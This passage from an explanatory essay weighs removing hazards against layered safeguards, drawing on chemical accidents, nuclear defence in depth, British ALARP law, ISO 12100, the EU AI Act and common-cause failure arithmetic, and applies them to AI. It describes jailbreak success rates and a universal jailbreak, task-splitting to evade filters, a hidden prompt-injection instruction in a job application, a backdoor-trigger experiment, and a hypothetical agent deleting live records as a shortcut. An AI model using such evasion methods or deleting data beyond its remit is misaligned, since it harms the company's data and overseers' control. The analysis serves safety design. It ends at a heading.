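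The National Research Council was more critical of how the owners had made their decisions. The owners had assessed hazards and reduced some of them, but had never systematically asked whether they could minimize, substitute, moderate or simplify. Some of the records were undated, handwritten and unsigned. Bayer told the committee that inherent safety was integral to its reviews, but in practice how it was considered depended on what the person leading each review knew.

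This history fits one premise of the permission argument, that the pressure to fix a hazard falls once safeguards surround it, but does not prove it. The owners also rejected alternatives because of cost, product purity and technical limits, and they might have done so even if no safeguards had been available. The Institute plant made carbaryl, one of its main pesticides, from a different starting material until 1978, when it switched to MIC.

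### Why engineers prefer removal

The first advantage of removal is that it needs no upkeep. Storing less of a dangerous chemical reduces the hazard without adding equipment that can fail unnoticed. The safeguards at Bhopal and Institute, by contrast, had to keep working for years in case of an event that might never happen, and the plants could keep producing when one failed. Unlike a broken production pump, which gets repaired because it stops output, a broken leak detector may go unnoticed until there is a leak.

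Inherent safety is also, in AIChE's description, so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process itself. This matters because people often disable safeguards for ordinary reasons. The operators at Institute bypassed the interlock while struggling with a restart and running short of solvent. The claim is weaker for measures that consume power or money, as the refrigeration unit at Bhopal did, and strongest for those that leave nothing to turn off.

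The third reason is that removing the hazard also protects against causes nobody has foreseen. A safeguard usually protects against particular events its designers imagined. Engineers still debate why the temporary pipe at Flixborough failed after working for two months. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, tests that HSE commissioned in 2000 found that mixing water with hot cyclohexane could suddenly raise the pressure by almost 4 bar, which might explain the failure. At Bhopal, Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the water in the tank, while others blamed workers washing out pipes nearby. Sabotage and careless washing require quite different safeguards, but a plant with only a few kilograms of MIC would have been much safer in either case.

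Reducing the hazard also helps emergency services. The National Research Council points out that they train mostly for common accidents, although rare large releases put responders in the most danger. In the early 1990s, Rhône-Poulenc calculated that if its largest tank at Institute lost all its MIC, the gas could be life-threatening up to 9 miles away. A smaller tank would shrink that area, which drills would do little to change.

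These advantages also reduce the judgment needed in a safety assessment. An assessor has to estimate how often a scrubber will be working and whether it can handle the release before giving it credit, but only has to measure a smaller stock to give credit for it. Someone must still check that the process has not become more dangerous in another way.

### When removal moves the hazard or comes too late

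Removing one hazard can create or enlarge another. A factory that keeps a smaller stock of a toxic chemical may need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the danger to the roads. In the 1930s, manufacturers began to replace toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer in a kitchen. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer through a property their designers had not thought to check. Removing a known hazard protects against unforeseen causes of that hazard, but not against an unforeseen hazard in the replacement.

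Something similar happened with MIC after Bhopal, when Union Carbide cut back shipments to its American customers. In 1986 one of them, FMC, built its own pesticide units on the Institute site. Fewer people along the transport routes were then at risk, but the move concentrated more of the country's demand for MIC beside one community.

AIChE accepts that probably no technology will be inherently safer in every respect, and advises designers to consider all of a process's hazards together. The National Research Council found that engineers lacked good methods for doing this. It recommended that specialists adapt techniques from decision analysis, in which people score each option on several measures and assign a weight to each measure. A company using these techniques must still decide how much river pollution to accept for a lower chance of a gas cloud, but it has to put that decision in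 writing.

In other cases, the hazard is what makes the product useful. Gasoline has to burn, so a refinery cannot eliminate its flammability. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example could not repair the software company's live database without access to it. But a refinery can hold less gasoline at a time and use simpler equipment. Even after showing that a hazard cannot be eliminated, an engineer still has to ask whether it can be reduced.

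Removing a hazard is also harder once a plant is running than while it is being designed. At Institute in 2008, changing the chemistry would have meant rebuilding a plant designed around liquid MIC. AIChE maintains that it is never too late to make significant improvements, and the end of above-ground storage at Institute supports this.

### Cost and the US rule on safer alternatives

The EPA has repeatedly reversed itself on whether companies must look for safer processes. It tightened its chemical accident rules in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again with its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024). The 2024 rule requires oil refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyze safer technologies and alternatives, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable, and must adopt at least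 one passive measure or an equally protective combination of active measures and procedures. The rule makes these companies study removing the hazard, but they can comply by adding safeguards instead.

In February 2026 the agency proposed to drop most of this requirement. Under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), existing plants would no longer need to do the analysis. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the requirement would apply only to certain newly designed and built processes. That would keep the analysis where removal is easiest but exempt the plants that already hold large stocks.

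The EPA's case rests on cost and lack of evidence. It estimates that the whole proposal would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year. About $169 million of that would come from measures that plants would no longer have to adopt, and another $27 million from assessments of practicability. Companies could comply by adopting safeguards, so the $169 million does not measure the cost of removing hazards. The agency also says it wants to end burdens where no specific data show that the rules have reduced accidental releases or would do so. This is a weak argument against the 2024 requirements. Many of their deadlines had not yet arrived, as the law firm Sidley notes in its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), so the requirements had had little chance to prevent releases.

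Accident costs give a rough idea of the possible benefits. The environmental law group Earthjustice, which opposes the proposal, reports in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that accidents at plants under the program have killed 113 people and caused $6.74 billion in property damage since 2004. That is about $300 million in damage a year, so measures costing $169 million would have to prevent more than half of it to pay for themselves through property alone. Counting deaths, injuries and evacuations would lower that share, but the requirement applies to only some of the plants in the accident figures, which raises it. The figures also cover two decades without a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, so they are a poor guide to the value of preventing one, which is the main purpose of cutting large stocks.

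The public sent about 31,000 comments on the proposal. In August 2026 Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year and advised companies to follow the existing requirements until then. In late September Earthjustice still described the rollback as a proposal.

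## The case for layered safeguards

Kletz's advice works best where a plant can run on less of a dangerous material. Nuclear power is harder to make safe this way because the process that generates the electricity also creates the danger. Nuclear engineers therefore rely on layers of safeguards, and much of the case for using them in AI comes from nuclear engineering.

### Why a reactor needs layers

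A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms into radioactive fragments. The fragments keep giving off heat as they decay, so operators must keep cooling the fuel even after shutting the reactor down. Avoiding the fragments altogether would mean giving up fission, and with it the electricity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) lists the fragments and their heat among a plant's inherent hazards, along with high pressures, energetic chemical reactions and the possibility of a power surge. An inherently safe plant would have to eliminate all of them, which appears to be impossible at any practical size. Designers can still eliminate some. For example, a plant with no combustible materials would be safe from fire whatever else went wrong. The agency agrees with Kletz that eliminating a hazard is more certain than guarding against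 it, because any engineered safeguard can fail.

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels of safeguards for the hazards that remain. Each level takes effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design and high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and return the plant to normal | Control systems, surveillance and regular testing |
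| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Dedicated safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit severe accidents | Additional equipment and accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation |

The first four levels mainly protect a series of physical barriers. In a water-cooled reactor, radioactive material would have to escape from the fuel, the metal cladding around it, the cooling circuit and the containment building before reaching the public.

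Preventing accidents takes priority over limiting their damage. Equipment generally performs worse once a plant has left its normal state, so measures that keep the plant in that state are more effective and predictable. The later levels limit the damage when prevention fails. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its explosion in 1986 spread contamination across much of Europe.

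Layers can also make safety easier to verify. The IAEA's advisers expected future plants to suffer severe core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation, according to the agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). Nobody can observe one safeguard for long enough to confirm a rate like that. But if a plant has several independent layers, each needs to be only moderately reliable, and engineers can learn from experience how often it fails.

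Suppose a designer wants protection that fails no more than once in a million demands. To be 95% confident that a single safeguard is this good, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands would give the same protection, and testers could check each with about 300 trials. Those 900 trials would not show whether the safeguards are independent, so engineers need separate evidence for that.

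Some weaknesses are hard to express as probabilities. The IAEA's examples include safety culture, single causes that disable several safeguards, and software reliability. This matters for AI because its safeguards are mostly software, and many are themselves AI models.

### How chemical engineers credit a layer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for generative AI "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The chemical industry has a method for quantifying a layer's worth, called layer of protection analysis.

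Analysts take one accident scenario at a time and estimate how often the event that starts it will occur. They then multiply this frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer doesn't work when needed:

accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × ...

If the result is above a target set in advance, the site needs more protection.

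British regulators and companies turned to layer of protection analysis after an accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. A gasoline tank overflowed because its gauge had stuck and a separate switch meant to stop the filling failed. The vapor exploded and injured more than 40 people. A task group from industry and government then suggested the method as a more consistent way to decide how reliable protective systems had to be, according to HSE. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* devotes more than 40 pages to applying it to a single scenario, the overflow of a storage tank.

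A layer must meet four conditions to be credited. It must be specific, meaning it is designed to stop the accident in question. It must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other credited layer. It must be dependable, which usually means failing no more than once in 10 demands. It must also be auditable, so that inspectors can test it and check the records.

A hypothetical depot fills a gasoline tank by pipeline. Its analysts set a target of at most one explosion from overfilling in 100,000 years, and they assume that every large overflow would explode. The figures below are invented, but the calculation is standard.

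| Event | Assumed rate | Accident frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks during filling | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| A separate alarm fails, or the operator does not respond | 1 in 10 demands | 1 in 100 years |
| An automatic shutoff valve with its own sensor fails | 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 10,000 years |

The result is ten times too high, and two measures the depot already has earn no credit. The alarm built into the gauge will not sound if the gauge is stuck, so it is not independent of the starting event. The wall around the tank contains spilled liquid, but vapor can drift over it, so it is not specific to an explosion.

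The depot instead installs a gas detector that stops the supply pump before a large cloud can form. The detector has its own wiring, staff test it on a fixed schedule, and it fails one in 10 times it is needed. The estimated frequency falls to once in 100,000 years, which meets the target.

The same calculation also covers reducing the hazard. A more reliable gauge would lower the first figure in the table. Storing diesel, which gives off far less flammable vapor than gasoline, would largely eliminate this scenario, so the depot would need few layers against it.

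The method can still give a layer too much credit, for example when a shutoff valve fails more often than the analysts assumed. But the calculation records how much credit each layer received, so an inspector can ask for the valve's test history and challenge the figure. AI companies give an inspector less to challenge because, unlike the nuclear and aviation industries, they typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk in their safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues.

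### Why AI developers want several safeguards

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) observe that fields that rely on layered safeguards have complex systems, severe consequences when those systems fail, and no way to predict everything that might go wrong. They argue that advanced AI fits this description, partly because new models may have dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect.

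#### No technique is dependable enough alone

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue against searching for one extremely dependable way to make AI safe, because they doubt that any single technique can make the chance of failure low enough for catastrophic risks. The evidence on current safeguards supports this view. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from taking even well-known and obviously harmful actions. In one public exercise, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, which a filter may miss if it checks each request separately.

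Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If any one of the ten is enough to prevent harm and they fail independently, all ten will fail together only once in 10 billion times. Even three independent techniques would fail together only 1 time in 1,000, a tenth as often as the single better technique. If the techniques all fail in the same conditions, the chance that they fail together stays at 1 in 10. Real techniques will fall somewhere between these extremes.

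Combining similar techniques may achieve little. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to misbehave when its prompt contained a secret trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together did not reliably remove the behavior. This is a reason to add safeguards that work even if training fails, such as limits on what a model can access.

#### A safety argument may contain a mistake

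A developer can have a convincing argument that a system is safe and still be wrong. Dung and Mai point out that even a mathematical proof covers only a formal definition of safety, which may be too narrow to rule out every catastrophe. Programmers can also make mistakes in safety code, and hardware can malfunction.

A small chance that a safety argument is mistaken can matter more than the risk estimated in the argument. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, but 1 in 100 such proofs is mistaken, and a mistaken proof leaves a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the proof to lower its estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the overall chance. A separate safeguard that stops nine disasters in ten would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

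A developer that believes it has removed a hazard still has reason to add a safeguard, because its tests may have missed something.

#### Layers buy time and raise alarms

In a severe reactor accident, operators usually have substantial time after the first fault to restore cooling before core damage becomes unavoidable. AI safeguards can similarly give developers time to respond. If a filter stops nine attacks in ten, an attacker will need ten attempts on average, and the nine failures leave a record. The developer can then close the account or repair the weakness before many others find it.

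Warnings are less useful when harm happens quickly. The maintenance agent described earlier could delete a customer database in seconds, before anybody read an alert. The company would need a safeguard that stopped the agent automatically, or a backup of the database.

Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve. Researchers do not yet know whether current training methods will produce AI systems that strongly resist being shut down. If that became a serious problem, developers would benefit from having another training method ready.

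#### Different threats need different defenses

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into stages and matches safeguards to each. For the maintenance agent, an input filter could look for malicious instructions in bug reports before the agent acts on them. A second check could compare the agent's plan with the company's rules, and a permission gate could block any command that deletes records. Monitoring could look for unusual behavior, and logs could preserve evidence for investigators.

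These safeguards cover different failures. The input filter would not help if the agent deleted records as a shortcut, without an attacker's involvement. The permission gate would stop the deletion whether or not an attacker prompted it, but it would not prevent the agent from revealing records it was allowed to read.

Some layers lie outside the AI industry. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences in case someone has used AI to design a biological weapon. This resembles the fifth level of nuclear protection because it applies after the developer's own safeguards have failed. However, there is little concrete evidence so far on how well most such measures work against AI risks.

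According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI lists defense in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse. Dung and Mai also cite the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, works best as one layer among several.

### Measured results from one layered system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a layered system that Anthropic tested against jailbreaks in early 2025. Anthropic had already trained the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to refuse dangerous requests. It added one classifier that screened what users typed and another that screened the model's answers and could stop an answer partway through. It trained both classifiers on examples that AI models had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

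The researchers tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Under layer of protection analysis, the model's own training would have earned no credit against these prompts, because it failed far more often than 1 time in 10. The classifiers would have passed the dependability test, because they let through about 1 in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Adding layers made a large difference in this case, at a cost a company could afford.

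The figure of 1 in 20 can change, though, because attackers learn. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions from a protected model. Of 339 participants, four succeeded on all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Nobody is looking for ways to defeat the shutoff valve on a gasoline tank, so its past failure rate is a better guide to its future one. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models until its classifiers improved also shows that a filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

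Evidence across the industry is mixed. Bengio and colleagues compare developers' figures for how often prompt injection attackers succeeded within ten attempts. The rate fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. Because the comparison is between models, it does not show how much of the improvement came from adding layers.

### Using layers alongside removal

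Safety engineers answer the charge that layers excuse leaving a hazard in place by saying that the principle of layered safeguards forbids using them that way. The IAEA holds that having several safeguards does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. Operators also may not use severe-accident plans to excuse design deficiencies at earlier levels. Under these rules, the managers at Bhopal would not have been allowed to leave some safeguards out of service on the grounds that others remained.

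The reply shows that the permission argument describes a misuse of defense in depth, but not that the misuse is rare. A nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down if its safeguards are missing, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether theirs are complete.

Engineers also routinely combine layers with inherent safety. Small modular reactors, a newer type that manufacturers could build in standard units, contain less radioactive material than large reactors and rely more on passive cooling, which needs no outside power. According to the IAEA, some designs are supposed to make severe core damage about ten times less likely. The agency still applies all five levels of defense to them, though it accepts that the smallest reactors may need much less at the higher levels. Reducing the hazard therefore changes how strong the layers must be. It can also create new problems,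 since one earthquake might damage several small reactors on the same site.

Layered safeguards can protect people until somebody removes the hazard. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, but the last, a switch, held and prevented a catastrophe. Ee and colleagues, who recount the accident, take it as a warning against relying on even a handful of layers. The United States kept nuclear-armed aircraft in the air on routine alert until 1968, when it reduced the hazard by ending those flights after another bomber crashed in Greenland.

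Some supporters of layered safeguards in AI do not expect them to hold indefinitely. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told a meeting at the United Nations in September 2026 that serious risks arise when a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He said that cybersecurity and human monitoring remain necessary but cannot be the only safeguards, because a capable system might persuade a person to help it instead of breaking through a technical barrier. He considers it "almost certain that there will be AIs smart enough to go through our defenses" if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment.

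## The view that safeguards justify deployment only under conditions

Kletz accepted that some plants need large stocks of dangerous material, and the IAEA wants designers to eliminate whatever hazards they can. Many safety rules build on this common ground by requiring an organization to remove the hazards it reasonably can and allowing it to rely on safeguards for the rest. The rules differ over what "reasonably" means and who decides.

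### The British test of "reasonably practicable"

The British test comes from the death of a man named Edwards, who was walking along an underground roadway in a coal mine when a section of it collapsed on him. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of training slides. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable", according to the legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

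In 1949 the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and is excused only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

British workplace safety law now applies the same test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") tells inspectors to presume that an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the employer can show that the measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

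Most cases fall between these extremes, and neither the courts nor HSE has set a formula for them. But HSE's guidance cites rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a measure may cost up to three times its benefit before the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

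Suppose a factory stores a toxic gas near homes, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large leak that would kill 50 people. If analysts value preventing one death at £2 million, the expected harm is £10,000 a year (1/10,000 × 50 × £2 million). Switching to a harmless substance would avert all of it but cost an extra £60,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the switch because it costs six times the value of the harm it averts. With a factor of 10, the factory would have to switch because the cost is less than ten times that value.

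Now suppose the factory already has a scrubber that costs £20,000 a year to run. The switch would make the scrubber unnecessary, and HSE's method deducts that saving from the cost of switching. But the scrubber already prevents some of the harm, so the switch would prevent less.

| Scrubber | Harm averted by switching, per year | Net cost of switching, per year | Cost divided by benefit | Must the factory switch? |
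|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10,000 | £60,000 | 6 | Yes |
| Stops 90% of leaks | £1,000 | £40,000 | 40 | No |
| Stops 50% of leaks | £5,000 | £40,000 | 8 | Yes |

The permission argument can therefore apply even to a careful assessment. Crediting the scrubber makes removing the hazard look disproportionate. If the assessors credit it with stopping 90% of leaks when it stops only half, they excuse the factory from a switch that the test would otherwise require. HSE partly addresses this by not accepting a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, and by expecting employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when arguing against a measure.

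HSE also ignores an employer's size and finances when judging its controls, according to slides from the Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2019). An employer may keep old equipment if upgrading it would be grossly disproportionate, but must strengthen its controls if new evidence shows that the hazard is much worse than people thought.

### The three-step method for machinery

The factory's managers could reduce the scrubber's influence on the decision by considering the switch before they give credit for any safeguard. Machine designers follow roughly that order under ISO 12100, an international standard. Standards Malaysia adopted the text unchanged as *Safety of machinery* (2012).

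The designer first identifies each hazard and estimates its risk. If the risk needs reducing, the designer works through three steps:

1. Inherently safe design. Where two moving parts could crush a hand, for example, the designer can widen the gap so that a hand fits safely, or narrow it so that no part of the body can enter.
2. Safeguarding. If design changes cannot practicably eliminate the hazard or reduce its risk enough, the designer adds protection such as a guard that stops the machine when somebody opens it.
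3. Information for use. The designer warns users about the remaining risks and describes any training or protective equipment they need.

After each step, the designer checks whether the risk is low enough and whether the change has created another hazard. Training cannot replace the first two steps where they are practicable. The standard puts design first because, as chemical engineers argue, safeguards can fail and people bypass them.

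Cost has less influence here than in the British test. Designers aim to reduce risk as far as practicable. They consider the machine's safety first, then whether it can do its job, how easy it is to use, and finally what it costs. A design can also become unjustifiable when technology allows an equivalent machine with lower risk.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) excludes safeguards from the first step, inherently safe design, which it defines as changing the machine or how it operates "without the use of guards or protective devices". A guard therefore doesn't count as inherently safe design just because it shipped with the machine. ISO is revising the standard, and a draft was open for public comment until September 2026, according to *Safety of machinery* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body.

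### Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts measures in almost the same order. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider of a high-risk AI system must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organizations that will use the system. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

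A provider can satisfy the article's first step by reducing a risk without eliminating it, and the article covers only risks that developers can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. These limits weaken the requirement, although "technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it does not mention cost. The article also lacks ISO's distinction between design and guards, so a provider could argue that an output filter is part of its system's design, even though the filter does not change the model.

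The article does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what standard. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using the "as low as reasonably practicable" approach to decide what is acceptable. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they define beforehand, which makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the results.

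Article 9 covers stand-alone AI systems for sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, it does not yet apply to either group. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were preparing.

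Even then, many AI agents will fall outside the article. An agent that maintains an ordinary software company's database is probably not high-risk. The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, in a separate chapter. The "design first" rule will therefore not directly govern the release decisions that mainly concern critics of layered safeguards.

### Compensating controls in information security

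Information security has rules for compensating controls, which are measures an organization substitutes when it cannot meet a security requirement as written. For example, a shop may depend on an old payment server that can no longer receive security updates. The shop might put the server on a separate network, restrict who can connect and monitor every connection until it can replace the server.

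The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which applies to businesses that handle card payments, lets a business substitute another safeguard for a required one under strict conditions. The business must document a legitimate technical or business constraint that keeps it from meeting the original requirement. The substitute must serve the same purpose, give similar protection and go beyond what the standard already demands, so a firewall that the standard already requires does not count. An assessor reviews the arrangement every year.

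The annual review addresses the concern in the permission argument that pressure to fix a hazard falls once safeguards surround it. If the shop could have replaced the server during the year, it can no longer use its old justification for keeping it. However, a weak assessor may still approve the same exception indefinitely, and the term "business constraint" is broad enough to include cost.

The payment standard requires shops to delete some data. A shop may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorized a payment, even in encrypted form. Encryption can fail or an attacker can steal the key, and the shop has no further need for the code.

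### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice on prompt injection

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The advice compares prompt injection, a hazard that AI developers cannot yet remove at its source, with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database never treats what a visitor types as a command.

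A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from its operator or a stranger, so it has no separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

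He advises developers to focus on limiting what a confused model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment. One rule is that a model processing a person's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the maintenance example, any customer can file a bug report, so the agent should not have the password to the live database while reading one.

Developers can also log the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and investigate failed attempts to use its tools. David C is wary of products whose sellers claim they stop prompt injection altogether, and of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

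If a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). A company can judge this by assuming his worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction to approve the application. If the model can only recommend people for interview, the recruiter may waste an hour on a poor candidate. If the maintenance agent reads bug reports and can delete live records, the company should ask whether it would give every customer its database password. If not, it should limit the agent's access or have a person do the repair.

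This is advice, and companies decide for themselves what they can tolerate. David C fears they will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases, and defaults improved only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics consider the conditions too lenient because the organization that profits from an activity makes the first judgment of what is practicable. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, from the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS, argues that the British test breaches European law. It opens with the deaths of two road workers who were electrocuted when the lighting tower they were moving touched power cables 7.5 meters above the ground. The tower could extend to 9.1 meters, and one too short to reach the cables would have removed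 that hazard. The European Commission took Britain to the EU's Court of Justice over the clause, but the court dismissed the case in 2007.

British employers who reject a safety measure must prove that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and an inspector can challenge their figures. HSE also usually compares an employer's measures with good practice, which it settles in discussion with employers, unions and safety specialists. When a technology is too new to have recognized good practice, employers have to compare the risk with the cost themselves. AI developers are often in that position, and most have no outside inspector. An AI company that promised to remove hazards "where practicable" would therefore have nearly as much discretion as one that promised that risks would be "sufficiently minimized".

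Others find the existing conditions too strict. *Legislation and proportionality*, in the safety magazine SHP, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 act under which HSE now applies the test. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

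A duty to remove every hazard would be stricter still. HSE notes that the risk from an activity disappears entirely only when the activity stops. If prompt injection cannot be eliminated, such a duty would ban every language model that reads outside text, including one that can only summarize public web pages. The worst likely result of using that model is a misleading summary, and many readers would accept that risk to save time.

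That defense of safeguards depends on knowing that the remaining risk is small. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that cost should count for less as the risk grows, according to UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide from Britain's pipeline operators. An organization would therefore need a very strong reason not to remove a hazard that could cause a catastrophe, but estimates of rare catastrophes are also the hardest to check. If the chance of a leak at the factory with the 90% scrubber were 1 in 1,000 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 40 to 4, and the factory would have to switch. AI developers seldom know the frequency of rare failures to within a factor of ten.

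## Whether the layers fail independently

The estimated probability of a rare disaster can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten if the safeguards against it tend to fail together. Layer of protection analysis multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities, which gives the right answer only if each safeguard is no more likely to fail when the others have failed. Engineers have worked on the problem of joint failures for about fifty years, and researchers have recently begun to measure such failures in AI models.

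### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose the maintenance agent issues a command that would delete customer records, and three safeguards could each stop it. Each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million.

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or weakness disables several safeguards together. For example, all three safeguards might run on the same server and stop working when it crashes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modeling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study.

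The simplest method, the beta-factor model, divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction called beta comes from causes that disable every safeguard at once, and the rest occur independently. If beta is one tenth, the calculation has three steps:

1. A shared cause disables all three safeguards in 1/10 × 1/100 of cases, or 1,000 in a million.
2. Each safeguard fails separately in 9/10 × 1/100 of cases, or 9 in 1,000. All three do so at the same time in (9/1,000)³ of cases, or about 0.7 in a million.
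3. The total is about 1,000.7 in a million, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

Joint failure is therefore about a thousand times likelier than the first calculation suggested, and almost all of it comes from shared causes.

| Number of safeguards | Joint failures per million, if independent | Joint failures per million, if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
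| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

A third or fourth safeguard adds almost nothing here. The company would gain more by moving the safeguards to separate servers. If that cut beta to one hundredth, all three would fail together about 1 time in 10,000. Even if only 1 failure in 10,000 were shared, joint failures would be twice as common as they would be if the safeguards failed independently.

Industrial equipment has a far higher proportion of shared failures than that. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggest betas from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% used in an industry handbook. Where shared causes account for most joint failures, the handbook's figures would understate the rate of joint failure by a factor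 of two to four.

These betas describe groups of similar devices, such as several gas detectors on one platform. A gas detector and an evacuation plan have less in common, so the model would probably overestimate how often they fail together. The rates also differed widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, so an assessor needs evidence about the particular site.

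### How safeguards decay

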